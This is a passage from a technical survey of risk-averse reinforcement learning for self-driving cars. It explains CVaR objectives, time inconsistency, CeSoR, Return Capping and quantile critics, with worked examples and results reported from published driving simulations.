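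In the first case, policies C and D return 8 on every wet drive and 5 on every icy one. On dry roads, D returns 9 every time. C returns 10, except that one dry drive in a thousand ends in a crash with a return of −990, so its average on dry roads is also 9. Because the two policies have the same average on every road, CVaR over roads is the same for both at any α, despite C's crashes. CVaR over single drives reflects the crashes because they are the worst of all drives. Nearly all of C's risk is within roads, where the variance is 899, compared with 0.23 across roads.

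In the second case, one dry drive in 500 ends in a crash that no policy can prevent, such as being hit by another driver, and returns −100. All other dry drives return 10, and wet ones return 8. Policy E slides off the road on every icy drive, for a return of −40, while policy F returns 5 on ice. The unavoidable crashes make up 0.18% of all drives, so with α at 0.1% they fill the entire worst 0.1%. CVaR over single drives is therefore −100 for both policies, despite E's failure on ice, while CVaR over roads clearly separates them.

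| Policy | α | CVaR over roads | CVaR over single drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (rare crash on dry roads) | 10% | 7.7 | −1.28 |
| D (no crashes on dry roads) | 10% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| E (slides off on ice) | 0.1% | −40 | −100 |
| F (copes with ice) | 0.1% | 5 | −100 |

In the second case, whether ice affects the scores over single drives depends on α. At α = 1%, some icy drives enter the worst fraction, and the scores become −50.8 for E and −13.9 for F. Lowering α removed the icy road from the calculation, even though a lower α sounds more cautious.

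At the same α, CVaR over single drives is never higher than CVaR over roads, because an opponent who can change the odds of each drive separately can do everything that an opponent who can only change the odds of whole roads can. A high score over single drives therefore guarantees a score at least as high over roads. This guarantee is of little use when unavoidable crashes have lowered the drive score to −100.

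Rigter observes that averaging within each model of the world makes sense if the policy will run many times, because the luck of individual runs evens out. That fits a fleet operator's accounts fairly well, but not the position of a passenger, for whom a crash does not even out. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also argue for averaging within each model, because they hold that systems such as autonomous cars are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. This may be true of the car's own mechanics, but it is hard to accept for traffic, because the hidden cars at Hoel's crossroads remain a matter of chance however much the policy learns.

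Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021) address both kinds of risk in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is an automated taxi that does not know the day's traffic when it sets out and may also get stuck at lights and pedestrian crossings. The worst journeys combine heavy traffic with bad luck at the lights. They extended Chow's result to this case and showed that, with CVaR over single journeys, the opponent can make both more likely, but the two increases multiplied together cannot exceed a factor of 1/α. At α = 1%, for example, it could make both heavy traffic and a run of red lights ten times as likely.

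They tested the approach on a simulated car that chooses a route over four types of road and learns about travel times on the way. The car receives 80 points for arriving and loses points for time spent. Over 2,000 trips, planners with different aims had these returns:

| The planner maximised | Average | Worst 20% of trips | Worst 3% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
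| CVaR, α = 20% | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| CVaR, α = 3% | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

The most cautious planner gave up about 20 points of average return to gain 18 on the worst 3% of trips. Another planner also maximised CVaR but assumed that each road type had its average travel-time odds, so it allowed for chance on each stretch but not for uncertainty about the odds. At α = 20% it scored only 20.42 on the worst fifth of trips, below even the risk-neutral planner. Some of that deficit may arise because it could not learn during the trip. The returns in this test measure delay, with no crashes, so the results show the trade-off in being cautious about journey times but give little evidence about the trade-off in driving safely.

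### Three meanings of safety on every road

People who say that a car should be safe on every road could mean at least three things.

Safety on every road could mean equal safety, the same level in every condition. A policy that returns 4 on dry, wet and icy roads meets this standard. Policy B returns 9, 8 and 5, which is unequal but better on all three roads. Equality does not determine how high the common level is, and a designer can achieve it by making the car worse on dry roads.

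They could mean a minimum everywhere. This is uniform safety, and it requires

$$S_\tau \ge m_\tau \quad \text{for every road condition } \tau$$

where S is a measure of the policy's safety in that condition and m is the least that people will accept there. The minimum may be lower on ice than on dry asphalt, and a policy is free to exceed it. If S is the average return and the minimum is 5 on all roads, B passes and A fails. Policy C also passes, despite its crashes on dry roads, so average return is a poor choice for S. A limit on the chance of a crash in each condition would be closer to what people mean by safety.

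Or they could mean protecting the worst fraction α, which CVaR over roads measures. This falls short of uniform safety because a rare road shares that fraction with more common ones. Suppose ice makes up 0.1% of drives and wet roads 9.9%. At α = 10%, B scores 7.97. A policy that returned 8.6 on wet roads and −40 on ice would score 8.11 and rank higher. Its slightly better driving on wet roads outweighs disaster on ice, just as slightly better driving on dry roads did under the plain average.

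The gap between CVaR and the worst road's return depends on how rare that road is. If no road can average more than 10 and CVaR is 7.7 at α = 10%, the average return can still be as low as −13 on a road that makes up 1% of drives, and −220 on one that makes up 0.1%. CVaR over roads equals the return on the worst road only when α is no larger than that road's share of drives. Designers rarely know that share, and where conditions vary continuously, as grip and visibility do, a single exact condition may have a share of zero.

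Maximising the average return on the worst road will keep every road's average above a common minimum if any policy can. But Greenberg and colleagues point out that in some problems the worst case is unavoidable, such as a fatal outcome in certain medical treatments, and the objective may then give no meaningful result. Maximising the worst return over single drives on public roads has the same problem. If a lorry can always swerve into the car's path, a careful policy and a reckless one have the same worst possible return, so the objective gives no reason to choose between them. A policy that stays parked might have a better worst case, so the objective could favour leaving the car in the garage.

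Averaging within each road first usually restores the difference, because the careful policy crashes less often. But the objective again fails to distinguish between policies if they all do equally badly on one road. Suppose the list of conditions includes a flooded underpass where any attempt to drive averages −100. The underpass is then the worst road for every policy that does better elsewhere, so performance on ice no longer affects the ranking. Separate minimums for each road avoid this problem. No policy meets the minimum in the underpass, but the designers can still check each policy's safety on ice and keep the car out of the underpass.

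### Plans that change during the drive

Risk measures other than the mean can also make a car abandon its own plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an abstract example that translates easily into driving. A car's route crosses a bridge that is icy on one drive in ten. If the bridge is clear, the drive returns 2. If it is icy, the car can wait, for a guaranteed return of 0, or cross, for a return of 1 nine times in ten and −2 once in ten, when the car slides.

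Before setting off, the car compares the two plans by CVaR at α = 10%. The worst tenth of drives are those with an icy bridge. They average (9 × 1 + 1 × (−2))/10 = 0.7 if the car plans to cross and 0 if it plans to wait, so it plans to cross. When it reaches the bridge and finds ice, it applies the same α to the rest of the drive. The worst tenth of crossings are now the slides, which return −2, while waiting still returns 0, so the car waits.

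The plan already allowed for ice, but the car's decision still changed because "the worst tenth" meant the worst tenth of all drives at the start and the worst tenth of icy crossings at the bridge. This is called time inconsistency. Here the change is towards caution, which people may well welcome, but the reverse can also occur. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a plan's CVaR is unacceptable at the start, although it would be acceptable one step later whatever happened in between.

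One remedy is to keep the original judgement and adjust α along the way. The opponent in Chow's version has already used its whole factor of ten to make the icy bridge certain, so it cannot also make a slide more likely. At the bridge, α therefore rises from 10% to 100%, and the car crosses because crossing has the higher average. The plan is now consistent, but the car becomes risk-neutral just as it reaches the ice. A designer who wanted the car to guard against the slide itself would have to start with α at 1%. The worst 1% of drives are all slides, so waiting is then the better plan from the start.

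Finding the best policy this way is harder than Chow and colleagues believed. Their identity holds for a given policy, but they also used it to search for the best one, step by step, with α as part of the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a related example, in which a policy that chose actions from the current state and α would have to take three different actions in the same situation to be optimal for starting α levels of 25%, 50% and 75%.

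Another remedy is to apply CVaR at every step to the scores of the steps that follow. This nested version is consistent over time, and Majumdar and Pavone recommend it for sequential decisions, but its caution compounds. In an example from Rigter, each of two steps goes well or badly with equal probability, and the worst two of the four outcomes have losses of 4 and 2. At α = 50%, ordinary CVaR is 3, the average of the two. Nested CVaR is 4, because it counts only the bad result at each step. Over a longer drive, with α at 10% and one decision a second, a disaster that required a one-in-ten setback in each of 15 successive seconds would count as certain, although its probability is one in a quadrillion.

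Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, describes a trade-off between measures applied once to the whole return, which are easy to interpret but can be inconsistent, and nested measures, which are consistent but can be hard to interpret. The entropic measure is an exception if later rewards are not discounted. Applying it step by step gives the same score as applying it once to the total, because each step's logarithm cancels the exponential from the step before. A car using it would keep to its plan at the icy bridge, but whether that plan was to cross or to wait would depend on β and the units of the reward.

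## Training on the worst drives

Scoring a policy by CVaR takes only a list of returns. Training a policy to have a high CVaR is harder, because the program has to work out which changes to the network would improve the worst drives. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) derived a version of the policy gradient that does this and used it to train a Tetris player. Their method, now the standard one, ranks individual drives rather than road conditions.

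### The CVaR policy gradient

In each round of training, the program runs N drives with the current policy and sorts them by return. It finds the return q̂ that marks off the lowest fraction α, discards every drive above it, and updates the network on the αN drives that remain:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

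The term in bold equals 1 for drives in the worst fraction and 0 for the rest. The terms after it are the ordinary policy gradient with the quantile q̂ as its baseline. The worst drives all have returns at or below q̂, so the factor R − q̂ is never positive for them and the program never reinforces a drive directly. It pushes the network away from the actions in those drives, and other actions become more likely only because the probabilities in each state must add up to one.

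Suppose a batch has 400 drives and α is 1%. The program keeps the four worst drives, with returns of −40, −12, 3 and 5, and discards the other 396. Subtracting the threshold, 5, from each return gives factors of −45, −17, −2 and 0. The last factor is 0, so only three drives determine the update. According to Greenberg and colleagues in the 2023 paper, using so few drives raises the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of 1/α, which is 100 here.

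### Why an ordinary critic misleads

A baseline's adjustments cancel out over all drives, but not once the program has discarded most of the drives.

Suppose tailgating occurs in every one of the worst tenth of drives, and those drives have returns between 0 and 4. With the correct baseline of 4, every factor is zero or negative, so the network learns to tailgate less. A baseline of 0 would make every factor zero or positive, and the network would learn to tailgate more. The quantile is the right baseline because the worst fraction must always contain the same share of drives. If a bad drive becomes less likely, a drive from the edge of that fraction takes its place, so the gain is the difference between q̂ and the bad drive's return.

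Tamar and colleagues showed that leaving out the baseline can make the error in the gradient arbitrarily large. Estimating the quantile from the batch leaves some bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

A critic's estimate generally differs from q̂, so it biases the gradient and can reverse its direction, as in the tailgating example. Removing the critic avoids this bias but makes updates noisier. This is a hard choice for driving, where the dominant methods, such as PPO, use a critic. The bias disappears if the program ranks whole road conditions instead of drives, because a policy cannot change how often each condition occurs.

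### Blindness to success

Discarding the best drives also removes the examples the policy most needs to learn from. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze.

An agent starts in one corner of the maze and earns 16 points for reaching a target. It loses one point per step, up to a limit of 32. The short route crosses a zone where, in one episode out of five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the zone. The expected loss to the guard is 6.4 points, less than the agent would lose on the long route's extra steps, so the short route has the higher average return. But the long route has the higher CVaR at α = 5%, because the worst 5% of trips by the short route are those with the largest quarter of losses to the guard, which average about 76 points.

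Early in training, the agent moves largely at random. It reaches the target by the short route in about 70% of episodes and by the long route in about 10%. It soon learns from the CVaR gradient to avoid the guard, and by about the fifteenth batch, up to half of all episodes take the long route. But an episode that succeeds this way is never among the 20 episodes with the lowest returns in a batch of 400. In those 20, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target and lost the maximum of 32 points. Because they all return −32, the threshold is also −32, every factor R − q̂ is zero, and the gradient vanishes. The final policy avoids the guard but never reaches the target.

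Greenberg and colleagues proved that chance is unlikely to rescue it. They say that a policy has a "tail barrier" of width β if the lowest fraction β of its returns are all the same. When β is larger than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

The program can escape only if a batch has too few of the identical bad returns to fill the worst fraction α. With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, a typical batch contains 100 such returns, and escape requires about 20 or fewer. The exponent is −2 × 400 × 0.2² = −32, so the chance at each update is at most about 1.3 in 100 trillion. Over a million updates, it is at most about one in 80 million. Larger batches reduce the chance further because the share of bad returns varies less from batch to batch.

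The theorem applies only when drives have exactly equal returns. A reward made up of many small penalties for distance, speed and comfort rarely produces such ties, but a sparse reward can. If Hoel's truck waited at the junction until time ran out, its return would be exactly zero, and a policy that waited on every run would have a barrier of width 1. Without ties, the program can learn to avoid the very worst drives, but it still discards the good ones.

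### Tightening α while seeking out danger

As a remedy, Greenberg and colleagues propose Cross-entropy Soft-Risk (CeSoR), which combines a schedule for α with a sampler that makes difficult conditions more frequent.

The schedule starts with α at 100%, so the agent learns from all drives, and lowers it linearly to the target over the first 80% of training. Training in the maze took 250 updates, with α at about 52% after 100 updates and 5% after 200. The updates therefore included the successful long trips while the agent was still making them.

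The sampler relies on the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding rare events. It describes the training conditions with a few adjustable numbers. In the maze, these are the chance that a guard is present and the average payment. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It draws 80% of the batch from the sampler's current odds and 20% from the original odds.
2. It runs the episodes and selects those with the lowest returns, typically about a fifth of the batch.
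3. It adjusts the sampler's numbers to make the conditions in those episodes more likely next time.

The sampler learns from the returns which conditions are difficult, so it doesn't require any information about what the numbers mean. Drawing a fifth of the batch using the original probabilities ensures that the program detects when other conditions become difficult as the policy changes.

Sampling guards more often would distort the objective, so the program weights each episode by its original probability divided by its new one. If the sampler raises the chance of a guard from 20% to 80%, an episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.25 and one without gets 4 (leaving aside changes in the payment). Drawing only from the worst fraction α would cut the variance of the gradient by at least a factor of 1/α, making up for the discarded data, but in practice the sampler can only approximate this.

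| Training method | Average return | CVaR, α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Plain CVaR gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR gave up two points of average return to gain 56 points of CVaR, and it beat the plain CVaR gradient on both measures. It needed both the sampler and the schedule. With only the sampler, the agent still failed to learn from its successful runs. With only the schedule, it learned the short route while α was high and had stopped trying the long route by the time α had fallen.

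Greenberg and colleagues explain that the sampler keeps the agent cautious while α is still high, but this explanation is incomplete because exact weights would cancel the extra guards on average. As a practical shortcut, they limit the weights to between 0.2 and 5, which may account for part of the effect. If the sampler makes a dangerous condition ten times as common, its episodes should get a weight of 0.1 but instead get 0.2, so the condition counts for more than its real share.

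CeSoR also requires control over the training conditions. A simulator provides this. A company that collects data on real roads can choose where and when to drive, but it cannot control whether a pedestrian steps into the road.

### The Driving Game

Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR on a simple driving task. The agent's car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds and has to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, or 20 times per episode, the leader picks an action at random, whatever the car behind is doing:

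| Leader's action | Probability |
|---|---|
| Drive straight | 35% |
| Accelerate | 30% |
| Decelerate | 24.8% |
| Change lane | 10% |
| Emergency brake | 0.2% |

The chance of at least one emergency brake in an episode is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%.

The agent acts every half second. It can hold its course, accelerate at 4 metres per second squared, brake at 6, or steer left or right. It has to learn to change lanes by combining turns. It observes its position and speed relative to the leader with a delay of 0.7 seconds, to represent reaction time. It earns reward for staying behind the leader, close to it and in its lane, matching its speed, accelerating smoothly and keeping to the road. It receives a penalty of 5 for every time step in which the two cars overlap.

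The researchers set α to 1% and trained each policy for 500 updates of 400 episodes, starting with six-second episodes and gradually lengthening them. A full-length batch drawn from the original odds contains about 16 episodes with an emergency brake, but the worst 1% is only four episodes. Even if all four included an emergency brake, the plain CVaR gradient would leave out about three-quarters of the emergencies in the batch. CeSoR's sampler made the leader turn and brake hard more often, until the average training episode was roughly as bad as the worst 1% under the original odds.

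CeSoR's CVaR, measured so that lower is better, was 28% lower than the baselines'. The plain CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, and its CVaR was worse than even the risk-neutral method's.

The risk-neutral car followed the leader closely and occasionally crashed. In one test episode, the leader slowed down several times in a row and the risk-neutral car ran into it. The car trained with the plain CVaR gradient avoided that crash, but it dropped much further back than it needed to. The CeSoR car left a larger gap than the risk-neutral car, used the accelerator and brake less often, and had none of these rare crashes. Driving instructors teach something similar, which is to leave room in case the car ahead stops suddenly, so that you seldom need to brake hard.

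The 28% reduction is in a mixed cost that includes distance, lane position and smoothness as well as collisions, so it does not mean 28% fewer crashes. The leader's random actions also create risk within a single road. The surface, weather and light never change in the game, so its results are no evidence of whether the policy would leave a large enough gap on ice.

### Keeping every drive but capping its return

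CeSoR finds more bad drives, but a program can also use the good ones. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every drive and replaces each return R above a cap C with C, so the objective becomes the average of min(R, C).

In the three-road example, suppose each entry in the table is the return of a single drive, α is 10% and the cap is 8. Policy A's returns of 10, 8 and −40 become 8, 8 and −40, and policy B's returns of 9, 8 and 5 become 8, 8 and 5. The averages are 7.52 for A and 7.97 for B. A's extra point on dry roads no longer counts, so it cannot offset the −40 on ice.

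Mead and colleagues proved that a policy with the highest capped average also has the highest CVaR if C equals the VaR of the best CVaR policy. The worst fraction α of drives contributes at most α times the best possible CVaR to the capped average, and the remaining drives contribute at most (1 − α) × C. The best CVaR policy reaches both limits, so any policy with the highest capped average must reach them too.

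The program applies the cap to the running total at each step. If the cap is 8 and a reward of 3 takes the total from 7 to 10, the policy receives only 1 point. Because the objective is again an average over all drives, the program can use PPO with an ordinary critic and avoid the bias that a critic adds to the CVaR gradient.

The correct cap depends on the best policy, which nobody knows at the start. The program therefore moves the cap gradually towards the VaR of its recent drives, but never below a minimum that the designer chooses. This minimum must be higher than the return of a policy that does nothing, or the updates can vanish as they did in the maze.

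Mead and colleagues tested the method on a version of the routing task that Rigter and colleagues had used. Each stretch of road has a random time cost:

| Road type | Cost (40% of the time) | Cost (30%) | Cost (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.3 |
| Street | 4 | 5 | 11 | 6.4 |
| Main road | 2 | 4 | 13 | 5.9 |
| Highway | 1 | 2 | 18 | 6.4 |

Main roads are the fastest on average, while lanes are slow but predictable. When training targeted the worst 5% of drives (α = 5%), Return Capping learned good routes much faster than the plain CVaR gradient. CVaR-PPO, which applies PPO, including its critic, to only the worst drives, came closer. It performed about as well as Return Capping in most runs, but two of its eight runs never learned to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of their main comparison and report them in an appendix. Return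 Capping's advantage over CVaR-PPO on this task is therefore mostly that its training fails less often.

The difference was larger in a harder version of the guarded maze. In the original, wandering loses at most 32 points, which is better than the worst trips past the guard. Mead and colleagues removed that limit, so wandering could lose about 160 points. This made the short route better than wandering, though still worse than the long route. All six Return Capping runs found the long route. Of the six CVaR-PPO runs, two found it, one settled on the short route and three never reached the target. None of the runs with the plain CVaR gradient reached the target.

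Return Capping is sensitive to the choice of minimum cap, though. In the maze, setting the minimum to the theoretically correct value gave worse results than setting it lower. With a high cap, a quick trip still earns more than a slow one, so the agent settles on the short route before it has discovered the long one. A lower cap removes the extra return for a quick trip.

This may explain a less favourable result in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026). In their maze, with α at 10%, Luo and Delage gave Return Capping the theoretically correct cap. It earned high returns but did not settle on the safe route in all ten runs. The plain CVaR gradient, which learned from only two episodes per update, failed again. Their own method succeeded more consistently. It adds a second, quantile-based objective so that good episodes also contribute. They were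 testing a rival method with small batches and without PPO, so the comparison isn't decisive. They left out CeSoR because it needs control over the environment's randomness.

### The distance to real traffic

None of these tasks includes a camera, a pedestrian or a change in grip. The routing car doesn't steer or brake. The follower in the Driving Game uses a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and shares the road with one other car.

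The events that matter in real driving are also far rarer. At 15 metres per second, a 30-second episode covers 450 metres. At the American average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, about one such episode in 1.8 million would include a crash. The worst 1% of episodes would contain about 18,000 crash-free episodes for each one with a crash. To concentrate on crashes, α would have to be around one in a million, so a batch would need four million episodes to leave four for the update. Return Capping would use all four million, but this wouldn't increase the number of crashes among them. CeSoR's sampler could produce more crashes, but only of the kinds it can create by changing its adjustable numbers. In the Driving Game, for example, it can make the leader brake hard more often but can't make a lorry shed its load.

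CVaR has another role in larger driving models, where it helps to choose among paths the model has already proposed. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) describes a model that takes in views from several cameras, proposes paths for the car and predicts how the scene might develop. It ranks the paths by their average scores, with deductions for a poor CVaR and for scores that vary a lot between predicted futures. The ranking cannot help if every proposed path is dangerous or if the predicted futures leave out the danger.

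## Learning the full distribution of outcomes

The methods in the last section learn about risk from the returns of finished drives. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates it instead. An ordinary critic estimates the average return that follows each state and action, while a distributional critic estimates how likely each possible return is, so the program can calculate an action's CVaR before taking it. No drives need to be discarded, because good and bad ones both help the critic estimate the distribution.

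### What the critic stores

Suppose a car is about to pull out at a junction with a partly blocked view. Pulling out earns a reward of −1 for that time step. With 80% probability the road is clear, and the rest of the drive has a return of 10. With 20% probability another car is coming. The rest of the drive then has a return of 10 if the other driver brakes and −40 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. The discount factor is 0.9.

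The critic learns by working backwards from the next state. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, give the rule, a distributional version of the Bellman equation:

$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r + \gamma\, Z(s',a')$$

Z(s, a) is the random return after taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy takes there. The D means both sides have the same distribution. The update takes the distribution at each possible next state, multiplies every return by γ, adds the reward r, and mixes the results in proportion to each next state's probability. At the junction, 10 becomes −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and −40 becomes −37. Going therefore returns 8 with probability 0.9 and −37 with probability 0.1. An ordinary critic would keep only the average, 3.5.

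A neural network can't store an arbitrary distribution, so researchers have to pick a format. The simplest is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only a mean and a variance. For the junction, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is 182.25, which gives a standard deviation of 13.5. An action that returned −1 nine times in ten and 44 once in ten would have the same mean and variance, so the critic would store the same Gaussian for a rare windfall as for a rare crash.

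The second format, C51, has 51 fixed bins along the range of possible returns, and the network outputs a probability for each. An updated return usually lands between two bins, so the program splits its probability between them. With bins at every multiple of ten, a return of 8 puts 80% of its probability in the bin at 10 and 20% in the bin at 0. Splitting blurs the distribution a little, but crashes can still form a separate cluster of low returns.

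The third format fixes the probabilities and lets the returns move. The network outputs, say, ten quantiles, each representing a tenth of all outcomes. At the junction the lowest would be −37 and the other nine would be 8. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, give the loss that trains the quantile at level τ, where u is the observed outcome minus the current estimate:

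$$\rho_\tau(u) = u\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}[u<0]\big)$$

For the 10% quantile, each outcome above the estimate pushes the estimate up with a weight of 0.1, and each outcome below pushes it down with a weight of 0.9. The pushes balance when a tenth of outcomes lie below the estimate. Implicit quantile networks (IQN) take the quantile level τ as an input, so one network can estimate the quantile at any level.

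### Choosing an action by its tail

Suppose waiting at the junction returns 3 for certain. Going has a higher average return, 3.5, so a risk-neutral car goes. At α = 10%, the CVaR is −37 for going and 3 for waiting, so a risk-sensitive car waits. With ten quantiles, the program only has to compare the lowest one for each action at this α. For larger α it averages more of them, and waiting has the higher CVaR at every α below 90%.

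Using CVaR in each state also changes how much rare road conditions count. If the car can detect ice, the ice is part of the state, and the critic learns a separate distribution of outcomes for icy roads. The worst tenth of that distribution then consists entirely of icy outcomes, however rare ice is. If the car can't detect ice, the distribution mixes icy and dry outcomes in the proportions seen in training. If 1% of drives are icy, they account for at most a tenth of the worst tenth of outcomes. In both cases the network has few icy drives to learn from.

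Reapplying the same α at every step can make the car abandon its plan, as it did at the icy bridge. The distribution also depends on how the car will drive afterwards, because a′ in the Bellman equation comes from some policy. Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, warn against training a critic for one policy and then picking actions by their CVaR, because the distribution describes what happens if the car returns to the original policy one step later. They train the policy and the critic together.

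### One policy with adjustable caution

Worst Cases Policy Gradients uses a Gaussian critic. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. The rule for the variance, Υ, is long as printed, but when the state and action fix the reward it simplifies to

$$\Upsilon(s,a) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\Upsilon(s',a')\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[Q(s',a')\big]\Big)$$

where Q is the mean return. At the junction, the average return is 10 if the road is clear and −15 if a car is coming, which gives a variance of 100 between the two cases. The variance left within them averages 125. Adding the two and multiplying by 0.81 gives 182.25, as before.

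The CVaR of a Gaussian is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q - \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\sqrt{\Upsilon}$$

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. At α = 10% the multiple is about 1.75, so the Gaussian estimate of the CVaR of going is −20, which is too high because the true value is −37. At α = 50% the estimate is −7.3, which is too low because the true value is −1.

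Tang and colleagues print a different multiple, φ(α)/Φ(α), which may be a misprint. If their code uses it, an α close to 0 gives the CVaR at 50%, and an α of 1 gives the CVaR at 84%. Lower values are still more cautious, but it is safer not to read their α as the share of bad outcomes the policy guards against.

The method's most practical feature is its adjustable risk setting, α, which an operator can change after training. The policy and the critic both take α as an input, and the program draws a new value at random for each training episode, so one network learns a range of driving styles.

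The experiments used two simple simulations, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a merge onto a motorway. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. Each of the other drivers randomly yields, ignores the car or speeds up. The policy loses 50 points for a collision, gets up to about 60 for a quick success, and gets nothing for failing to finish. In earlier trials the collision penalty was raised to 1,000, and the cars often didn't attempt the manoeuvre at all.

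After training, they made the traffic up to 15 metres per second faster and also denser, and ran each policy 100 times in each of six such settings. On the left turn, the policy at α = 0.02 always got across without a collision, while PPO collided in 15% to 49% of runs. The merge went less well:

| Policy | Collisions in harder traffic | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
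| α = 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| α = 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| α = 1 | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG (maximises the average) | 1–5% | 95–99% |

At its most cautious, the car merged every time in the traffic it was trained on but almost never in unfamiliar traffic. Stopping may be the right response there, but a car stopped at the end of a slip road is also a hazard, which this reward does not account for.

At α = 1, the method should optimize much the same objective as DDPG, the actor-critic method it builds on. Yet on the left turn in ordinary training traffic, the α = 1 policy collided in 15% of runs and DDPG in none. Some of the benefit of lowering α therefore comes from starting with an unusually poor risk-neutral setting.

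The trained policies also ran, without retraining, in CARLA, a widely used 3D driving simulator. At the cautious setting of α = 0.2, the car made every left turn safely, but at α = 1 it collided in 42% of them. On the merge, the cautious setting reduced collisions from 24% to 2% and raised the success rate from 76% to 83%.

### Quantile networks in uncertain traffic

In *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) trained a network with 200 quantiles to maximise the average return, and used CVaR only afterwards, to choose actions. Tang and colleagues warn against this approach. The car turns at a T-junction where the other drivers are either passive or aggressive. Aggressive drivers don't brake for a car in their lane. The simulator picks one type at random for each drive, and the car isn't given this information, so driver type works like a hidden road condition.

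They set α to 70%, which ignores only the best 30% of outcomes. Collisions fell from 1.68% to 0.70% over four versions of the junction, with 10,000 test drives in each. Average crossing time rose from 5.16 to 6.19 seconds. Nearly all the extra time came from one version, a right turn with a platoon of cars, where crossing time rose from 6.98 to 10.83 seconds and collisions fell from 1.15% to zero. In the other three, the car took about a tenth of a second longer.

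In one drive, 1.2 seconds into a right turn, the hardest acceleration, 5 metres per second squared, had the highest average return, because a quick crossing was likely and the long tail of bad returns had little weight in the average. An acceleration of 2 metres per second squared had the best CVaR. The car crashed when it chose actions by average return, but got through when it chose them by CVaR.

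Bernhard and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can be inconsistent over time, but prefer to keep the risk measure adjustable on the road. The mismatch probably matters less at α = 70% than it would at 1%, because at 70% the cautious car usually agrees with the policy the critic was trained for. The choice of risk measure can matter more. They also tried the Wang measure, which reweights the whole distribution instead of cutting it off. It did about as well as CVaR in three versions of the junction, but in the version with the platoon, the car using it never crossed within the time limit.

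Kamran and colleagues use an implicit quantile network at junctions where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Like Tang's group, they draw a new α for each training episode. They add a shield, a run-time check that replaces any action that would be unsafe under worst-case assumptions. Because of the shield, the car never collided. The network learns to cross the junction without triggering the shield.

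They therefore measured crossing time and how harshly the shield had to intervene, using the squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of its emergency manoeuvres. With noisy sensors and mostly uncooperative drivers, the results were:

| Policy | Crossing time (seconds) | Intervention cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 7.75 | 92.29 |
| Quantile network, fastest α | 8.80 | 43.09 |
| Quantile network, most comfortable α | 11.08 | 25.50 |
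| Ordinary network that learns averages | 21.40 | 14.17 |

The quantile network is a useful compromise. The ordinary network needed the least intervention but took about twice as long. Kamran and colleagues chose the best of ten α values after seeing the results, so the results somewhat overstate their method's performance. They also found that the distributions changed with other drivers' behaviour. The network takes the last five observations as input, and when an approaching car slowed to yield, the predicted returns for accelerating improved.

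### Fewer lane violations, more collisions with cars

Mavrin and colleagues ran a larger safety test in CARLA, although safety was not their main subject. They trained a quantile critic with a bonus for actions that might turn out unusually well, to speed up exploration. They then let the same trained critic drive in two ways, choosing actions by their mean or by their 10% quantile. The second rule uses VaR instead of CVaR. Each version drove 1,000 episodes, or about 100 km. Dividing the distance by the reported distance between infractions gives approximate counts:

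| Infraction | Km between infractions, mean | Km between infractions, 10% quantile | Count, mean | Count, 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the opposite lane | 1.35 | 4.55 | 73 | 23 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 3.54 | none | 28 | 0 |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 16.41 | 52.33 | 6 | 2 |
| Hitting a car | 1.53 | 0.70 | 64 | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **171** | **175** |

Mavrin and colleagues correctly conclude that the cautious agent was significantly safer on almost every individual measure except collisions with cars. But these were the most common kind of collision, and they more than doubled, raising total collisions from about 98 to 152. The average impact with a car fell from 1,079 to 497 in the simulator's units, but the combined impact rose slightly because there were more than twice as many collisions.

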